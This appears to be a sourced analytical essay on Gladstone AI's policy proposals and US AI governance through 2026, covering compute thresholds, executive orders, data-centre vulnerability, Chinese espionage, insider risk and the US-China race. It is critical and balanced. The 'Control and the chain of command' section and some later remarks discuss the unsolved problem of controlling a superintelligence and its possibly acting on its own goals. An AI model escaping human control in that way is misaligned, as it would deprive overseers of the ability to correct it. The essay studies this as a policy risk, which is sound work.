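In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of rules on access to AI chips around the world. They came closer than anything else to the supply-chain controls Gladstone wanted. President Trump rescinded them and began promoting exports of American AI, a change that CNAS (2025), a security think tank, describes as a move away from restriction. He had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and with it the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold that Allen had described as the government's settled approach.

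Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also went against Gladstone's position on open models. Its first part aims to remove regulatory barriers and promote open models, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. A government that wants other countries to build on American AI has reason to favour models that anyone can download.

Compute thresholds have survived in law, where they trigger duties for developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and requires the largest of them to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. By August 2026 three states had laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP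 poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. The same figure is the top boundary in Gladstone's example, where crossing it would mean a ban. Critics think the EU threshold is becoming outdated. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site about the EU's AI law, cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the heaviest state-level approaches failed while more moderate ones became law.

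The hard cap still has supporters outside government. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* describes how the US could enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP on training and a limit on the computing speed at which models may run.

Congress has not created FAISA. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model bill for an agency with almost the same name, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, the bill also provided for permits, hardware monitoring, civil liability and emergency powers. It closely resembles Gladstone's proposal, but these ideas were circulating widely at the time, and there is no evidence that the group took them from Gladstone. A more modest 2026 House draft, the Great American AI Act, would give legal standing and funding to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal office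 that began as Biden's AI Safety Institute, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Some labs now want more federal oversight than the government has been willing to impose. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework, and eight days later Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out in detail how federal law would override state law, but had said much less about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. Gladstone's 2024 report did suggest example thresholds, though few people liked them.

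The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for government reviews of "covered frontier models", according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Less than two weeks earlier he had postponed signing a similar order because he feared it could weaken America's competitive edge, according to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The reviews may be less voluntary in practice. ARI alleged in August that the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, the US had a kind of licensing without the law or published rules that Gladstone wanted to go with it.

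On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another executive order, which made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI of any kind, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The same day he published a separate voluntary accord, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Vice President JD Vance welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Gladstone wanted measures like these audits, but with a regulator that could punish companies for failing them.

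Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton also took over the White House's AI portfolio, which includes broad domestic technology and economic policy questions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton is now responsible for AI risk, a role the brothers once struggled to find anyone in government filling, though nothing on record suggests that their report is the reason.

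## The 2025 report on securing a US superintelligence project

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his manifesto *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by MEI, a Washington think tank. By then, the Harris brothers were working out what such a project would involve, so that nobody would have to do it for the first time in a crisis.

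Jérémie and Edouard Harris published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025. It examines whether the government could protect a superintelligence project from theft and sabotage, control the AI it built and stop the people in charge from abusing it. They take no position on whether to launch one. Edouard said that month on *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that it was not clear a project would be the right decision, but that somebody had better have thought it through. The report's tone is less neutral. Its introduction refers to America's "historic opportunity" to build superintelligence, and its last paragraph calls on the country to "take the reins of history".

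The brothers spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with former special-forces operators, who looked for ways to disable it. In the public version, rows of asterisks of random length replace the sensitive passages. Perrigo reported for TIME, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that according to the brothers an unredacted copy had circulated in the Trump White House. Hiding attack methods is reasonable, especially if the weaknesses are still there, but it means the public has to take some of the most alarming findings on trust.

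### Fragile data centres and Chinese parts

One of the former operators estimated that an attack costing about $20,000 could destroy a key component of the $2 billion data centre. When the brothers asked the site's security lead how long repairs would take, he said at least six months and perhaps a year. Nobody tested either estimate, but the security lead had no obvious reason to exaggerate his own site's vulnerability. The fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. On The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard said that practically every data centre has the same weaknesses, but one tour and some interviews are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

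Repairs would take so long partly because many components are on back order for years, and some come only from China. Harris and Harris expect China to keep parts for its own data centres as the race intensifies, "mysteriously" slowing deliveries to American sites. They add that a clever Chinese government would never announce this, and that Americans would blame ordinary shortages. They may be right, but slow deliveries would be poor evidence of this, because ordinary shortages would look the same.

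Chip supply is a separate weakness. The report calculates that the Arizona factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, could produce about 11.5 million H100s a year if it made nothing else, more than a five-gigawatt data centre could power. This assumes 20,000 wafers a month, 80% of them usable, and 60 chips from each. However, each chip needs packaging, the step that connects it to its memory, and almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity is in Taiwan. A plant planned for Arizona would provide only about a tenth of that capacity in 2028. Intel could package some chips in North America, but if China invaded Taiwan before 2028, the US might be unable to finish many of the AI chips it made.

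Harris and Harris conclude that a project would need new data centres, because nobody has found a way to retrofit existing ones against the most capable states. One security expert told them that even protection against those states' more routine operations would take at least a year and a half. They therefore want construction to start before anyone knows whether superintelligence is near. Even if it is decades away, they argue, the chips and power plants will still be useful, as the fibre-optic cables of the dot-com boom were. This is a good argument for the chips and power plants but a weaker one for the extra security, which ordinary customers may not want to pay for.

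They also want limits on lawsuits against these projects. Former counterintelligence and special-operations personnel told them that Chinese entities secretly fund American environmental groups to delay construction with lawsuits. Edouard later claimed on Limitless, a technology podcast, that foreign adversaries finance most groups that protest against major infrastructure. He gave no figures, which makes the claim weak support for restricting people's access to the courts.

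The supply-chain argument has held up better. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) finds that American companies still regularly buy circuit boards, optical parts and cooling equipment from China, and that the government has yet to produce the high-security data-centre standards it promised in 2025. Attacks on data centres are also no longer hypothetical, since Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But a wartime strike in the Gulf is only weak evidence about covert sabotage in the United States.

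### Has China penetrated every lab?

Harris and Harris write that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all of America's frontier labs, and they support this partly with public cases. Chinese hackers sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees, which shows that they tried to get in. Others obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft and used it to reach sensitive cloud data, a serious breach but not one of a frontier lab. The most relevant case is that of a former Google engineer accused of taking AI trade secrets for Chinese firms.

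That case has since become stronger. In January 2026 a jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to House committee testimony from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank (Mahmood, 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). Ding had stolen more than 2,000 pages, some about how Google runs its AI data centres. The conviction proves that he stole valuable AI secrets from Google for China's benefit, but not that China has got into OpenAI or Anthropic.

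The brothers rely on anonymous sources for the word "all". A former defence official with long counterintelligence experience told them that every lab was almost certainly "severely penetrated". A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable model and copy it without detection. He said managers knew about both and left them unfixed for months. OpenAI told Perrigo that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, but that they "appear outdated". Both accounts could be true, since the researcher did not know whether anyone had fixed the problems after he left. The brothers also accept that security at the labs has improved somewhat.

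Greg Allen, who had thought the 2024 plan's cap on compute politically hopeless, partly agreed with the Harrises this time. He told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already hacked their way to Nvidia's intellectual property, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. This is a good reason to think China could get into the labs, but it does not show that China has. The Harrises write elsewhere that "we should assume" the Chinese government knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets. That is a sensible assumption for a security planner, but their executive summary presents it almost as a finding.

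They also write that, according to lab insiders, foreign states were "regularly" stealing the weights of leading models. The 2024 plan had said only that thieves might already have stolen weights. Mahmood repeated the stronger claim to Congress in 2026, but his only source was Gladstone's report, so his testimony does not confirm it.

Mahmood has much better evidence of distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic reported more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is hard to reconcile with regular theft of weights, because a company that had the weights would have little need for fake accounts. Chinese spies may be keeping stolen models from Chinese companies, but Harris and Harris assume that Beijing shares the secrets it steals with its leading firms.

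Lohn (2026) is more measured in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to the commission that had proposed the AGI project. Lohn, a Georgetown University researcher, says China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but has more now that the best models give an advantage in hacking. To find out what an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Mythos can do, China has to steal it. Lohn has no doubt that China is trying to acquire American expertise, chips and models, but he cites no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

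### Chinese nationals as insider risks

The brothers think the labs' staff are one of the easiest ways to infiltrate the labs. A senior researcher at one lab told them that well over half of frontier-lab researchers were born abroad, and that a "pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officials said Beijing puts pressure on people through their relatives in China, at first by limiting the relatives' healthcare or careers and eventually by imprisoning them. They said it targets people of Chinese ethnicity, including some American citizens. In one story, Chinese students at Berkeley panicked during a power cut because they could not make a compulsory check-in.

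The evidence that China coerces people abroad is better than the evidence that it has coerced lab researchers. Mahmood notes that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and Lohn says that China has used rewards and threats to bring AI researchers home. But the Berkeley story comes from one anonymous former official and concerns students, few of whom would have had any secrets to pass on. Mahmood also says that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American labs and research institutions took their first degree in China, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them Chinese agents have approached or how many agreed to help. Ding agreed to help, but Mahmood traces his thefts to a meeting with Chinese intelligence officers and mentions no threats against his family.

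On The Cognitive Revolution, Jérémie himself cited the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War as the extreme to which such an argument can lead. He said the brothers were "not happy to have to report this" and that nobody suffers more from the coercion than Chinese people themselves, but that someone had to say it without fear of being called names. The report praises Chinese researchers' contributions and proposes expanding a programme that helps national laboratories hire foreigners. It also calls for detailed checks on where people's families live and where they have travelled, continuous monitoring of their communications, and legal protection for labs that dismiss people who fail the checks. The brothers do not propose screening by ethnicity, but officials who followed their emphasis on it would end up suspecting American citizens because of what a foreign government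 might do to them.

Lohn does not mention Gladstone, but he draws a different lesson from the same coercion. He wants the US to admit more foreign students and make foreigners feel welcome, because it has a good record of keeping them and because American policies that repelled them have helped China recruit. This approach would allow careful vetting for the most sensitive jobs but not general suspicion. The brothers themselves say that an expert can explain in ten minutes an idea that makes training ten times more efficient. A researcher whom the US drove back to China could take many such ideas along.

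### Control and the chain of command

Harris and Harris argue that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence reliably, so a project to build one would need independent technical experts with enough authority to slow the project down.

If the project did solve that problem, a handful of people would command the most powerful technology ever built. Secrecy makes this worse, because preventing leaks requires keeping the group small. The brothers asked nuclear specialists how to divide authority over something so dangerous. They learned that base commanders have limited authority to act without the president when time is short. A superintelligence project could similarly let operators make narrow decisions quickly and send larger ones to someone more accountable to voters. The brothers recognise that the comparison is limited, because the operator of a nuclear weapon chooses roughly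 where to aim it and whether to launch, whereas someone typing instructions to a superintelligence could ask for almost anything.

Much of this part of the report is therefore a list of questions, such as how many people should approve a major decision and how to remove a leader whom a foreign power has compromised. Its firmest proposal is for overseers to talk directly to the project's researchers and protect whistleblowers. Dozens of people in government and the labs had complained to the brothers that company policy teams filter what officials hear.

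Harris and Harris think the Department of Energy would be the most likely owner because it has experience with supercomputers, security and nonproliferation. But most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could manage such fast-moving research daily. The brothers suggest a partnership in which the labs build the AI and the government supervises security, control and the chain of command. Private investors would pay for most of it in return for a share of the profits from models that were safe to sell. This would save public money but also give the investors a reason to push for early sales.

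Oversight would be harder still because the project would include secret attacks on its rivals. The former operators told the brothers that no data centre can be made completely secure, so its defenders have to disrupt the adversaries who threaten it. If an adversary destroyed the best-protected site, the project would have to stop or move to a less secure one, where thieves could copy its models. A footnote credits Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, with pointing out that the project would face this choice only in a race. A country that just wanted to stop others from building superintelligence could wait and rebuild.

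### Racing for a lead that China can steal

The 2024 plan treated competition between labs and countries as a cause of danger and proposed working towards a treaty. The 2025 report says that the race with China has already begun and that falling behind would be disastrous. No national-security professional the brothers spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They still hope for an agreement eventually, but only after engineers have built tamper-proof chips that would let each side check what the other is doing, which they think is years away. The 2024 plan also listed verification as an unsolved problem, so the main change is in what they want the US to do in the meantime.

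The Harrises want the US to gain a substantial lead, but they argue that the government should delay China's progress and secure American labs before it pushes research forward. If China can copy whatever the labs produce, faster American research speeds up both countries and neither gets ahead. Edouard said on Limitless that under current conditions, "winning is kind of not really winning". A real lead would give researchers time to work on control, and better intelligence on China might even let the US decide not to build superintelligence at all.

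The case for security does not depend on a race. Lohn, who doubts that China is running the same race, still wants Congress to demand proof that AI companies can protect their technology before helping them. The case for racing is weaker. A lead gives time for safety work only if the leader is willing to use it that way, and a project that exists because of fear of China would be hard to stop. Edouard also said on The Cognitive Revolution that a superintelligence built with today's methods might give its country little advantage, because it would "do its own thing". If he is right, neither country has much to gain from building one first.

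Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told the brothers that reckless racing makes loss of control more likely. He read their report as a warning against a national project, because such a project would need so many repairs, compromise so many American values and give so much power to a few people. He would rather try to rebuild trust with China, though he admitted this might be naive. Jérémie replied that both dangers are real, and that people who take one seriously tend to ignore the other. He and Edouard describe a dilemma in which AI safety researchers want everyone to slow down, while security officials are sure China would cheat.

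The AI Now Institute, an industry critic, argues in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" because it implies that if one company does not build it, another will. Rival countries might also speed up because each expects the other to. Jérémie told Limitless that this worry is "very, very overplayed" because both sides were already acting as if they were in a race. His main example was a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, announced within days of OpenAI's Stargate project.

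That investment shows that China takes AI seriously, but not that it is racing towards superintelligence. Lohn thinks American companies are trying to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China wants cheap, freely available models that spread as widely as possible. The US loosened its export controls in late 2025, but by the following April China had bought none of the newly permitted chips, according to the US commerce secretary. A country that put speed above everything else would probably have bought them. Beall (2025), the brothers' former partner, told Congress that there are two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one towards superintelligence. Lohn's evidence suggests that China has joined the commercial race, but leaves it uncertain whether China is also racing towards superintelligence.

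In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* said the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance". The brothers continued to argue for attacks on Chinese AI projects. Jérémie told Limitless that the US should respond to small acts of sabotage early, while its responses can also be small, because escalation becomes more dangerous as the stakes rise. Such responses might deter China, or China might retaliate against each one. Edouard said defence was the first priority, and that he and Jérémie were developing security standards for data centres that could withstand attacks by foreign states.
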